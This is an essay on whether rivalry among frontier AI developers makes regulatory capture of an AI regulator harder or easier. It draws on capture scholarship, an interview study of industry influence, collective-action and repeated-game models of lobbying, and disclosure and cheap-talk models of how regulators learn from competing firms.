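# Does rivalry among frontier AI developers check or ease regulatory capture?

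## What capture means, and why a few AI companies could achieve it

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry. Scholars have looked for it in railways, airlines, broadcasting and banking. In artificial intelligence, the concern is mainly about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Only a handful exist, and they hold most of the technical knowledge a regulator would need. Whether rivalry among them makes capture harder or easier is an open question.

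Suppose a regulator has to decide how often outside testers should examine a developer's models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Annual tests would be cheap, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts small updates at nearly one a week, so a yearly test could describe a model that nobody uses any more. Testing every update would probably be wasteful, since some only fix bugs. The right interval depends on how much staff time, computing power and delay a test involves, how far a typical update changes what a model can do, and how often the developer's own checks have found something alarming. The developer knows all of this, and the regulator has to rely mostly on what the developer tells it. If the developer protests that quarterly tests would be ruinous and the regulator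 settles on once a year, has the firm captured the regulator?

### Getting one's way is not capture

The outcome alone doesn't show whether a regulator has been captured. A firm may get the yearly tests it wanted instead of quarterly ones, but the public loses nothing if quarterly tests would find nothing more. Or a regulator might order frequent tests for good reasons of its own, and the rule might benefit a large developer with a standing team of testers because it hurts smaller competitors more. Capture requires both that the public interest called for a different decision and that the industry's influence is the reason the regulator didn't make it.

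Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars constantly confuse these situations. One of their examples is US regulation of workplace cotton dust. The economist Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms stopped asking for changes to the rule once they had paid to comply, and he presumed that they now valued it as a barrier against newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive because of inertia, the many veto points in American politics, or public support.

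Their own definition is strict. Capture is regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it has to supply three things:

- an account of the public interest definite enough that somebody could show it to be wrong (for instance, that no model should stay in public use for three months after a substantial change without an outside check);
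- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, say from quarterly tests in the draft to yearly tests in the final rule;
- evidence that the firms intended the shift and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition exceptionally demanding. Engstrom (2013) points out that any charge of capture presupposes some view of what the public interest was to begin with, and so depends on a difficult counterfactual. Evidence of a motive also doesn't prove that anyone acted on it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission could be made useful to the railways and would come round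 to their view. Carpenter and Moss note that the letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission, establishes only that one interested observer predicted this. They can name just one American agency that comes close to meeting the definition, the defunct Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into air transport, and even there they find intent hard to prove.

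They also stress that capture comes in degrees. It is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, and weak when industry influence has reduced a rule's benefit but the rule is still worth having. Requiring a yearly test that ought to be quarterly is probably weak capture. The distinction matters for sceptics such as Dickinson (2026). In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules that bind them, and would rather leave new technology to the general law of contract, tort and crime. Dickinson has other reasons for restraint, including how little legislators can foresee, but capture is a reason not to regulate only if it is strong.

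Capture can lead to more regulation or less. In the classic theory, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established firms acquire regulation that keeps newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get the rules weakened or left unenforced.

The demand for intent fits AI less well than the rest of the test. If the developer had honestly reported its engineers' hours but left out the failures that earlier tests had caught, and the regulator had no other figures, the interval would still be wrong because the industry held the facts. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, though they grant that their standard may miss some cases. A wider definition, which counts steering by dependence as well as by intent, is more useful where the firms hold nearly all the knowledge. It includes information capture, which works through the regulator's reliance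 on knowledge that the regulated firms hold or select, whether or not they select it with a purpose. The wider definition also makes capture easier to allege, which is a reason to keep the other requirements, including a causal link between what the firms supplied and the resulting rule.

### How AI companies influence policy

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues examine which channels of influence AI companies use. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group, and spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees worked in the United States and a few in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then employed by a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of possible mechanisms and asked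 which mattered most in AI policy. Two team members then coded the transcripts independently.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What the companies do | Does it rest on their expertise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Frame which risks count; promote their own standards and metrics | Largely |
| Advocacy | 13 | Hold private meetings, dinners and briefings; work through trade associations | Partly; access counts for more |
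| Academic capture | 10 | Fund laboratories; supply computing power that universities lack | Largely |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts about models; publicise favourable examples | Almost wholly |
| Status | 7 | Present "builders" as the people who really understand AI | Largely |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for sponsored content; co-host events | Little |

The last column is an inference from what the interviewees described, and Wei and colleagues do not sort the channels that way. Their category of information capture includes agenda-setting, information management and information overload, which means giving officials more material than they can assess. Only one interviewee mentioned overload.

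A former congressional staffer explained that expertise gives companies an advantage because they like to fight over technical details, where an official who disputes their numbers is like someone arguing with the military about its own statistics. How often to test a model is one such detail, and an official who agrees to discuss it purely as a matter of cost per test has already let the firms frame the debate. But the same staffer recalled a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange's experts, several of them former senior officials, mixed helpful information with points that served the company. A regulator can't simply refuse to listen to such experts, because it would lose the useful information too.

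In one interview, an expert at a technical research organisation said, "By far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus," and thought governments were often very deferential to industry. Trade associations can make a position look like a consensus even when it isn't one. If the expert is right, developers who contradict each other in public give up a valuable source of influence. But this is one person's judgement, and it concerns how policymakers react to agreement, so it leaves open whether they learn anything from disagreement.

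Most of the interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three talked about companies using policy against competitors. One of them thought this was not yet a goal because AI developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully, a reason that would not apply for long.

The study is good evidence of the channels industry uses to influence policy, but it records only what experts noticed, so it can't show how much any channel changed a rule. Most of the interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had. The experts named 14 different goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, far more than any other goal. This range of goals makes it hard to apply Carpenter and Moss's test to AI, because the test first requires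 a definition of the public interest.

### Who holds the knowledge at the end of 2026

The main American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek make up most of the rest of the field. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* describes frontier development as largely the work of firms in those two countries. Ball lists the safeguards that matter most at the frontier, including checking training data for security vulnerabilities, hardening models against manipulation, watching for illicit use, and giving models to government for testing before release. Ball argues that only the developer could take primary responsibility for any of them.

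Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, start from similar premises: regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and developers' incentives do not match the public interest. They recommend that lawmakers begin with broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build public capacity. This approach depends heavily on that capacity, because without it developers will decide what a principle such as "models must be safe" means.

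Some of the thinking about regulation has come from inside the companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called for reporting requirements that would let regulators see into frontier development, and discussed licensing it. Its co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, who were not writing on their employers' behalf. Their involvement is influence by any definition, but the paper asked for more oversight of their employers. It would be odd to call that capture unless the licences would mainly have kept newcomers out, as a follower of Stigler would suspect.

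Public expertise is thin by comparison, especially in the United States. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is in charge of assessing new models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The federal road-safety agency crashes vehicles itself, publishes the data and sets standards, whereas AI companies share details of their models by voluntary agreement. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not released it when CBS News' *White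 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the following month. CAISSI also borrows expertise from the private sector. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the centre.

Britain has gone further. Its AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before release, and the government has promised it another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October. The same package includes a laboratory for AI and biological security, with £100 million from the government and, according to LBC, up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) says the companies' share will be model credits and access. The laboratory therefore depends on two developers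 for part of its resources, whether or not anyone intends it to.

The industry may still want a well-informed government. techUK, which lobbies for technology companies, had asked for more money for the institute, and ABC News reports that OpenAI urged American policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support. But firms may simply prefer a well-funded tester to a regulator with enforcement powers, and the requests fit either motive.

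Neither body is a regulator. The British institute notes beneath de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that it is a research organisation inside a government department. The European Union has come closer. Schuett and colleagues explain that its AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and to report serious incidents to an AI Office. But there is no full AGI regulator, meaning a public body with authority over the most capable AI systems and a record of decisions long enough to examine for capture. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that could match people across most intellectual work.) The evidence on how rivalry affects capture therefore comes mostly from legislatures and existing agencies, starting with California's 2024 safety bill, SB 1047. It may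 not fully apply to an AGI regulator, because a company that fights a bill once has less reason for tact than one that will face the same officials every month for years.

### Rivalry over rules

Two companies can compete for the same customers and still want the same law. If OpenAI and Anthropic would both rather face yearly tests than quarterly ones, their competition in the market doesn't help the regulator hold out for the more frequent tests. It might even strengthen their preference, since each would fear a delay that let the other release first. Fewer tests would then be a shared interest, meaning an outcome that all the developers prefer.

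In rivalry over rules, by contrast, developers want different outcomes from the same rule, often because they run their businesses differently. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. Ball observes that these developers often cannot monitor how people use their models. A legal duty to monitor would therefore burden them much more than it would a company that sells access through its own servers, even if the two never compete for the same client.

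There are three main views of how rivalry among frontier AI developers affects capture. The most pessimistic is that it hardly matters, because there are so few firms that they can easily join forces to seek the weak rule they all want. A more hopeful view is that rivalry keeps the regulator informed, because if one developer exaggerates the cost of testing, its competitors have the knowledge and motive to contradict it. The third view is that developers will compete to influence the regulator, each pressing for a testing rule that burdens its competitors more than itself.

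## The case that a few firms combine easily

The pessimistic view starts from a general theory of groups. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the American economist Olson (1965) argued that firms which want the same thing often won't work together to get it. When an industry wins a weaker rule, every firm in it benefits, including those that gave nothing to the campaign. Each firm therefore has a reason to free ride, or benefit without contributing. Olson thought large groups would usually fail for this reason unless someone forced their members to contribute or rewarded them separately for doing so. He thought small groups had a much better chance.

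### Four firms and four hundred

Suppose a regulator proposes quarterly tests, and the developers consider spending $50 million on lobbying, advertising and research to get yearly tests instead. Allowing for the chance that the campaign fails, the industry expects to gain $400 million from it. If there are four equal firms, each expects to gain $100 million, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still expect to come out $50 million ahead. If there are 400 equal firms, each expects to gain $1 million, and none would pay for the campaign alone.

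If n equal firms share a total benefit B that costs C to obtain, a firm will pay the whole cost itself when B/n is greater than C. Here, that happens when there are fewer than eight firms.

The 400 firms could split the bill, each paying $125,000 and making a profit of $875,000. But if every contribution raises the campaign's expected benefit in proportion, one firm's $125,000 adds $1 million to the industry's expected gain, and that firm receives only a four-hundredth of it, $2,500. With four firms, each firm's share of the bill is $12.5 million, which adds $100 million to the industry's expected gain. The contributor receives $25 million of that, twice what it paid.

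The number of firms matters less than how much the largest firm stands to gain. If one of the 400 would receive a fifth of the benefit, or $80 million, it would pay for the campaign alone, and the other 399 would benefit without paying.

Having only a few firms doesn't eliminate free riding. If the campaign is all or nothing, each of the four firms would prefer one of the others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a subgroup which gains enough to pay for everyone has trouble punishing those who don't contribute, because refusing to go ahead would hurt the subgroup itself. Still, four chief executives can settle who pays what in one meeting, which 400 can't do.

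The public is in a much worse position than the 400 firms. If the weaker rule costs Americans the same $400 million, each of them loses a little over a dollar, which is less than the value of an afternoon spent reading about test intervals.

### Why politicians go along with it

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), explained why elections don't correct this. People vote every few years for a representative who will decide thousands of questions, so they have little reason to learn about any one of them, such as test intervals. Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year. He thought an informed public would have rejected it in a direct vote.

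Political parties need votes and money, and an industry can supply some of both. A representative who turns down ten large industries gives each a reason to back somebody else at the next election. The people who lose a little from each industry's privileges rarely form a coalition that could save the representative's seat. ProMarket (2021) traces part of this argument to Olson, from whom Stigler took the idea that compact groups of producers organise more successfully than consumers. Dickinson applies the same reasoning to the largest technology companies.

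The argument probably applies better to a testing rule than to an oil quota. Drivers could at least see the price of petrol, but testing too rarely somewhat raises the chance that a dangerous model stays in use, and most people would never find out they had faced that risk.

Sam Peltzman's 1976 paper, *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, models how much an industry gets from regulation. In the model, a politician gains support when the industry's profits rise and loses support when consumers pay more. The politician lets the price rise only until the support gained from further profit no longer outweighs the support lost. The regulated price therefore settles between the competitive price and the one a monopolist would charge. By the same logic, developers who would like no compulsory tests might get yearly ones, which in Carpenter and Moss's terms would usually be weak capture.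 If a serious accident drew public attention, the politician would have to give the industry less.

*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes a later essay in which Peltzman defends Stigler's broader insights but qualifies the claim that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit.

Olson also saw a limit to the power of small groups. He argued that an industry is normally the only organised force in matters that concern it alone, but that it faces organised labour and other large groups on questions that divide the whole country. If Olson is right, developers would probably have more influence over how often a regulator tests models than over whether the regulator exists.

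### How the firms stay together

Paying for one campaign is easier than staying united for years. Suppose the four developers campaign every year, with the same costs and benefits each time, and agree to split the bill. In any year one of them could withhold its $12.5 million and let the others cover the gap. Game theorists describe its choice with three payoffs:

- R, the reward, is what a firm gets each year while everyone cooperates. Here it is $100 million less the firm's share of the bill, or $87.5 million.
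- T, the temptation, is what the firm gets in the year it stops paying while the others carry on. It keeps the full $100 million.
- P, the punishment, is what it gets in every later year, after the others have responded. They could refuse to contribute, leaving it to run the campaign alone or go without one. It would pay the $50 million and keep $50 million.

The answer also depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is how much a firm values a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. If δ is 0.9, next year's dollar is worth 90 cents today. Cooperating for ever is worth R/(1−δ). Breaking ranks is worth T now and P in every later year, or T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever

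δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

For the four developers, this comes to 12.5/50, or 0.25, so cheating pays only if a firm values next year's dollar at less than 25 cents. The threat is believable because the other three save money by carrying it out.

The condition is not much harder to meet with 400 firms. None of them would ever pay for the campaign alone, so the only way to punish a cheat is for everybody to stop contributing, which leaves the cheat with nothing.

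| | 4 firms | 400 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the bill | $12.5 million | $125,000 |
| R, each year of cooperation | $87.5 million | $875,000 |
| T, the year of breaking ranks | $100 million | $1 million |
| P, each year afterwards | $50 million | $0 |
| Lowest δ at which cooperation lasts | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The larger group has the lower threshold. Paul Pecorino, an economist who has modelled tariff lobbying as a repeated game, reached a similar conclusion. According to *Trade Associations*, an article on why lobbying groups survive where cartels fail, he showed in 1998 that the critical discount factor does not necessarily rise with the number of firms. In *Market Structure, Tariff Lobbying and the Free-Rider Problem* (2001), he used the same threshold to measure how hard it is to keep firms together, and found that some changes that make an industry less concentrated have ambiguous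 effects. Part of the reason is that a large group has more to lose if cooperation collapses.

But these results assume that everyone can see who has paid. *Imperfect Monitoring and the Free-rider Problem in Tariff Lobbying* drops that assumption and finds that Pecorino's 1998 result no longer holds.

If the others take k years to notice that a firm has stopped paying, the firm receives T for k years instead of one, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). Four firms would notice a missing quarter of the budget at once, so their threshold stays at 0.25. If 400 firms took ten years to notice a missing 1/400 of the budget, their threshold would rise from 0.125 to about 0.81, and if they never noticed, no amount of patience would be enough. Punishment is also harder for the 400, because each gives up $875,000 a year by abandoning the campaign over one cheat.

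Developers that undercut each other's prices every few months could still pay for the same lobbying campaign. *Trade Associations* starts from the observation that large lobbying organisations exist and are effective, while large commercial cartels are rarer and seem difficult to sustain. One likely reason is that a member of a price-fixing cartel can take customers from the others by secretly cutting its price, whereas a firm that doesn't pay its lobbying dues gains only the money it saves.

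### Whether a race would break the agreement

Frontier developers may believe they are in a race whose winner takes an enormous prize. That belief could undermine their cooperation by making them give less weight to the long term and by making it more tempting to break with the group.

Suppose each developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance every year that one of them will get so far ahead that it no longer needs the others. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 would then behave as though the factor were 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, which is well above the 0.25 the four firms need. The yearly chance would have to exceed about 72 per cent before the shorter horizon alone made it worth withholding $12.5 million.

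The temptation to defect is the more serious problem. A developer might defect by endorsing quarterly tests if officials would reward it with quick approval of its next model while its competitors waited. If that head start were worth $1 billion in expected profit, T would rise from $100 million to $1 billion and the threshold from 0.25 to about 0.96. Even a patient firm, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no fear of the race ending, would then defect.

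So the size of the prize matters mainly when breaking with the others helps a firm win it. Saving its share of the lobbying bill won't help much, but supporting a rule that slows competitors might. The view that developers will compete to capture the regulator concerns the incentive to seek such rules. If a rule would delay everyone equally, a race could even keep the firms together, since each month of delay hurts all of them more and R rises too.

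These figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. But the conclusion about temptation holds as long as a head start is worth far more than the rule the firms are lobbying for.

### What studies of other industries have found

Stigler was less sure than many who cite him that having few firms gives an industry an advantage. He wrote that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave, and he called it only "plausible" that a more concentrated industry can invest more in a campaign for legislation.

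Stigler's own test covered 11 occupations, including barbers, dentists and lawyers. He compared the year in which each American state first required a licence with the occupation's size and the share of its members who worked in large cities, where they would presumably find it easier to organise. He expected larger and more urban occupations to win licences sooner. Nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected. The rest were often in the opposite direction, and Stigler conceded that the results were "not robust".

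Later research on market concentration is just as mixed. In *Political Representation in Concentrated Industries* (2017, first circulated in 2002), Hart reviews quantitative studies that had largely failed to confirm Olson's view. Hart then follows five companies that dominated their markets, including IBM, Intel and Microsoft, and concludes that Olson's theory has some merit but can't by itself explain their political behaviour.

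In *New Evidence for the Theory of Groups*, Drope and Hansen looked at industry associations instead of individual firms. They found that more concentrated industries are more likely to have politically active associations, as Olson would predict.

The strongest evidence against him comes from *Competition and political organization* (2012), in which Bombardini and Trebbi examined whether the firms in an industry lobby alone or together. They used the reports that American lobbyists must file with the Senate, which name the client and the issue, to pick out lobbying on trade policy. In the 2011 draft, they matched 3,448 clients to their industries by hand and calculated, for up to 346 industries between 1999 and 2001, how much of the money came from individual firms and how much from trade associations.

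Individual firms accounted for about two-thirds of lobbying spending in an average industry. In roughly 40 to 55 per cent of industries, firms acting alone did more than nine-tenths of the lobbying, and in another 15 to 20 per cent, associations did.

Bombardini and Trebbi found that firms in concentrated industries lobbied alone more often, whereas Olson's theory implies that they should find it easier to act together. When the four largest firms' share of an industry's output was ten percentage points higher, the share of lobbying that firms did alone was about 1.4 points higher, or around 0.8 points after allowing for other measures of competition. Firms also lobbied alone more where customers couldn't easily replace one company's product with another's. The effects are modest and the study shows only a correlation, but it covers far more industries than Hart's case studies do.

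Their explanation is that a maker of a distinctive product can ask for a tariff on foreign versions of it and then raise its price without losing many customers. A firm whose product is much like its competitors' gains little from a tariff of its own, because customers would switch if it raised its price, so it does better to join them in seeking protection for the whole industry.

An AI developer has good reason to lobby alone when it seeks a government contract or an exemption for itself, but it can't easily get its own liability law. Bombardini and Trebbi cite survey evidence that firms lobby jointly mostly for general laws, and the powers of an AGI regulator would be a matter of general law.

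Firms can also lobby alone for the same policy. Four developers could each send their own lobbyists to ask for yearly tests, and the Senate records would show four firms lobbying alone. That is one way to reconcile the study with Drope and Hansen's result. A concentrated industry may well have an active association while its largest members spend most of their lobbying money separately.

Firms may still lose influence by acting separately. In an earlier version of their work, Bombardini and Trebbi found that industries which relied more on associations got higher tariffs and other trade barriers, though they couldn't explain why. The expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought industry consensus was by far the biggest channel of influence, which would suggest one reason.

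Small groups have trouble with free riding too. *Free riders among the rent-seekers* examines American antidumping petitions, in which firms ask the government for protection from imports sold at unfairly low prices. Fewer firms took part where an industry had many members, as Olson would expect, but fewer also took part where it was highly concentrated. The number of participants influenced how much protection the industry received. This resembles the four-firm example, in which one developer would pay for the whole campaign and the other three would let it.

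Scattered groups have also won many victories, and having few members is plainly neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to get its way. According to an essay on American regulation in ProMarket, farmers won federal protection although farming was decentralised, while the railways had big losses as well as big wins as Congress revised the Interstate Commerce Act.

### When the firms want different things

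The argument is weakest where it assumes that the firms agree. In the example of the $50 million campaign, the four developers might instead be divided over yearly tests. Two would gain $300 million each. The other two already run excellent weekly tests, which their customers value, and would each lose $100 million if the regulator stopped requiring their competitors to do something similar. The four firms would still expect to gain $400 million overall, but two would pay for the campaign and the other two would pay to defeat it.

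Small numbers help both sides of such a dispute. As Stigler noted, the qualities that make a group politically effective, such as wealth and ease of organisation, also make its opponents effective. Two dissenting developers could organise as easily as the two that wanted the weaker rule, and would know just as much about testing.

Opposition can also come from outside the industry. Stigler studied American states' weight limits on lorries in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. Texas and Louisiana let lorries that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, carry only half the load of those that served only one. But across the country the limits were looser where farmers owned many lorries, presumably because farmers wanted heavy lorries and had the political power to insist on them. *Lobbying Competition Over Trade Policy* reports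 that in more than 40 countries, manufacturers who buy an industry's products similarly lobby against the protection it seeks.

Ball expects many organised groups to lobby an AI regulator, including schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies whose work AI may threaten. They would make it harder for the developers to get their way, but the public wouldn't necessarily gain, because professions that want protection from AI have their own interests.

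Defenders of the pessimistic view can accept all this and reply that developers do want the same thing on some of the most important questions. Liability is the clearest case. Under Ball's proposal, developers could choose to accept oversight by private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The scheme can work only if developers value that protection enough to join. Most of them presumably do, because people can misuse any capable model.

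Developers may also share an interest in secrecy. Ball thinks they will worry about giving a government body commercially sensitive information, in case an aggressive regulator, or another agency that obtains it, uses it against them. A developer might like to see its competitors' test results, but if the same rule has to apply to everyone, it may well prefer that all the results stay confidential, unless its own are unusually good.

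The regulator's powers also threaten all the developers. None can be certain that its next model will pass every test, so each has reason to fear an official who can stop a release, search a laboratory or impose a large fine. A developer that is sure of its own safety work might welcome such powers, but it would also have to be confident about its future models and future officials.

Developers may also face little organised opposition on secrecy and enforcement powers. Hospitals and media companies care a lot about what AI systems are allowed to do, but probably much less about whether a regulator can demand a developer's internal test records. Olson's observation that an industry is normally the only organised force in its own affairs would then apply to these issues, even if AI as a whole divided the country.

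Developers that share an interest can still disagree over the details. For example, a law might protect developers from lawsuits only if they monitor how customers use their models. Developers that publish their models' weights would also want the protection, but they would have reason to oppose the condition because they often couldn't meet it.

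## The case that rivals keep the regulator informed

When developers disagree over the details of a rule, each has a reason to tell the regulator what the other would rather leave out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that such competition brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition sometimes does this, but is sometimes unnecessary and often isn't enough.

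### What a test costs

Suppose an outside test costs $20 million, but the regulator knows only that the cost is between $1 million and $100 million, with every figure in that range equally likely. The regulator will require frequent tests if they are cheap and occasional ones if they are expensive.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, know what testing costs. Alder already tests its models every week and wants its competitors to be required to do the same, so it gains if the regulator thinks tests are cheap. Birch rarely tests and gains if the regulator thinks they are expensive. Both have verifiable evidence, which they can withhold but can't fake. Birch has receipts for $20 million of staff time and computing power. Alder has a contract with an outside tester to do the whole job for $20 million.

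If only Birch speaks, it will show its receipts without saying whether there were further bills. The regulator then learns that a test costs at least $20 million. If it takes that at face value and picks the midpoint between $20 million and $100 million, it will settle on $60 million. If Alder also produces its contract, which proves that a test costs at most $20 million, the regulator knows that the cost is exactly $20 million.

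The order in which they speak doesn't matter. Alder gains by correcting the regulator's estimate whenever it is above $20 million, and Birch gains by correcting it whenever it is below, so neither has anything to add only when the estimate is exactly $20 million. The regulator must be able to tell a real contract from a worthless one, but it doesn't need prior knowledge of testing or have to think about anybody's motives. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for prior knowledge and for thinking about motives.

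### What silence means

A sceptical regulator might not need Alder. Suppose Birch is the only firm with evidence, and it shows nothing. The regulator's first estimate might be the average of the whole range, $50.5 million. But if the true cost were higher than that, Birch would have shown its receipts. So the cost must be between $1 million and $50.5 million, and the regulator lowers its estimate to the average of that range, $25.75 million. Birch would also have shown its receipts if the cost were above $25.75 million, so the estimate falls to about $13.4 million, and then by the same reasoning to $7.2 million. The kth estimate is 1 + 99/2ᵏ million dollars, which approaches $1 million as k grows.

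Birch therefore does worse by staying silent than by telling the truth. Partial disclosure doesn't help either, because a regulator that sees receipts for $10 million will assume there are no others. Birch does best to show receipts for all $20 million.

This reasoning works only if the regulator knows that Birch holds evidence, what kind of evidence it could be, and which way Birch wants the decision to go. If Birch had privately decided that it would profit from frequent tests, it could say nothing and let the regulator lower its estimate to $1 million.

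Doubt about whether the evidence exists also gives Birch somewhere to hide. Suppose there is one chance in four that nobody has measured the cost. The regulator's best estimate after silence is then $34 million, and Birch will speak only if the true figure is higher. To check this, note that silence can arise in two ways:

- nobody has measured the cost, which happens a quarter of the time and leaves an average of $50.5 million;
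- Birch has measured it and found it to be below $34 million, which also happens a quarter of the time (three-quarters times one-third) and gives an average of $17.5 million.

The two are equally likely, so the regulator's estimate is the average of $50.5 million and $17.5 million, or $34 million. Because the true cost is $20 million, Birch stays silent and the regulator overestimates by $14 million, even though it reasons correctly. Alder's contract would correct the mistake. Milgrom and Roberts find that in some settings a decision-maker needs both competition and scepticism.

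### Claims that nobody can verify

The regulator can use receipts to check what a test cost last year, but it also needs judgements it can't check that way, such as how much the next few updates are likely to change what a model can do. Game theorists call a claim "cheap talk" if making it takes no money or effort and nobody can check it.

Suppose the right interval between tests could be anything from zero to 12 months. Birch knows the right figure but always wants an interval two months longer. If the regulator believed whatever Birch said, Birch would add two months. If the regulator subtracted two months to correct for this, Birch would add four, so the regulator can't believe any exact figure Birch gives.

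Crawford and Sobel, who founded the study of such games in 1982, showed that an expert with a moderate bias can still make a credible rough statement about which part of the range the answer lies in. Here, Birch can tell the regulator whether the right interval is shorter or longer than two months. The regulator chooses one month if it hears "shorter" and seven if it hears "longer", the middle of each range. When the right interval is exactly two months, Birch would like four. Four is equally far from one and seven, so Birch has no reason to lie when the right interval is shorter or longer than two months. But the information is so rough that the regulator chooses seven months even if the right interval is three.

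Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, added a second expert. In their model both experts know the right answer exactly, everyone knows how each is biased, and the decision lies on a single scale. The experts speak in turn, the second having heard the first, and the decision-maker can't commit beforehand to a way of treating their answers. They found that:

- one round never brings out the whole truth;
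- if both experts lean the same way, consulting both is never better than consulting one;
- if they lean in opposite directions, consulting both is always better, and a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

The second result implies that a regulator may not learn more by asking more people in the same industry. If a third developer, Cedar, also wants longer intervals, it has no reason to correct Birch's exaggeration. Alder does have a reason to correct it, although its own account will be slanted too.

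The regulator can't reliably solve this by asking Birch and Cedar separately and adopting whichever interval is shorter. If Cedar answers three months, Birch can't lengthen the interval by answering five, and it doesn't want to shorten it, so it may as well tell the truth. But as Battaglini (1999) explains in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, the two developers could agree beforehand to answer five, and neither would then gain by breaking the agreement. The arrangement also fails if the developers occasionally make honest mistakes.

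Battaglini finds a similar weakness when experts with opposed biases report separately on a single scale. In theory, both can disclose fully if their biases add up to no more than half the scale's range. Suppose the range is twelve months, and Alder prefers an interval between tests that is two months too short, while Birch prefers one that is two months too long. Their biases add up to four months, which is within the limit of six. But full disclosure depends on the regulator reacting to contradictory answers in peculiar ways that deter both firms from lying. If either answer could be an innocent error, a regulator that expected honesty would give some weight to each, so both firms would slant their answers.

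### When a rule has several parts

Suppose the regulator also has to decide how many days each test should last. Birch wants longer intervals between tests than the regulator does, but agrees with it about test length. Cedar agrees with the regulator about intervals but wants shorter tests. The regulator can ask Cedar about the interval and Birch about the length. Each developer's answer then affects only the part of the rule on which it agrees with the regulator, so neither can gain by lying.

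Battaglini (2002) proves that full disclosure is almost always possible when there is more than one such dimension and more than one expert, however large the conflict of interest. The experts' disagreements with the regulator don't have to divide as neatly as Birch's and Cedar's, because the regulator can combine the parts of the rule into new questions.

Put the rule the regulator would choose with full knowledge at the point (0, 0). The first number is extra weeks between tests and the second is days cut from each test. Birch would most like (4, 1) and Cedar (1, 4), and each dislikes a rule in proportion to the square of its distance from that favourite point. The regulator lets Birch's answer move the rule only in the direction (1, −4), so that each extra week between tests comes with four more days of testing. If Birch moves the rule t steps that way, the squared distance from its favourite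 is

(4 − t)² + (1 + 4t)² = 17 + 17t²,

which is smallest when t is zero. Among the rules its answer can bring about, Birch prefers the regulator's own choice. Cedar's answer moves the rule only in the direction (4, −1), and the same sum shows that Cedar can't do better either. Between them, the two directions reach every possible rule, so the regulator gets all the information it needs.

The construction fails if the two favourites lie on one straight line through (0, 0), that is, if x₁ = αx₂ for some number α. This happens if Cedar wants (8, 2), which is Birch's complaint in a stronger form, or (−4, −1), which is the exact opposite. A direct opponent is the ideal witness when developers can show receipts, but a developer that objects to a different part of the rule may be more useful when their judgements can't be verified.

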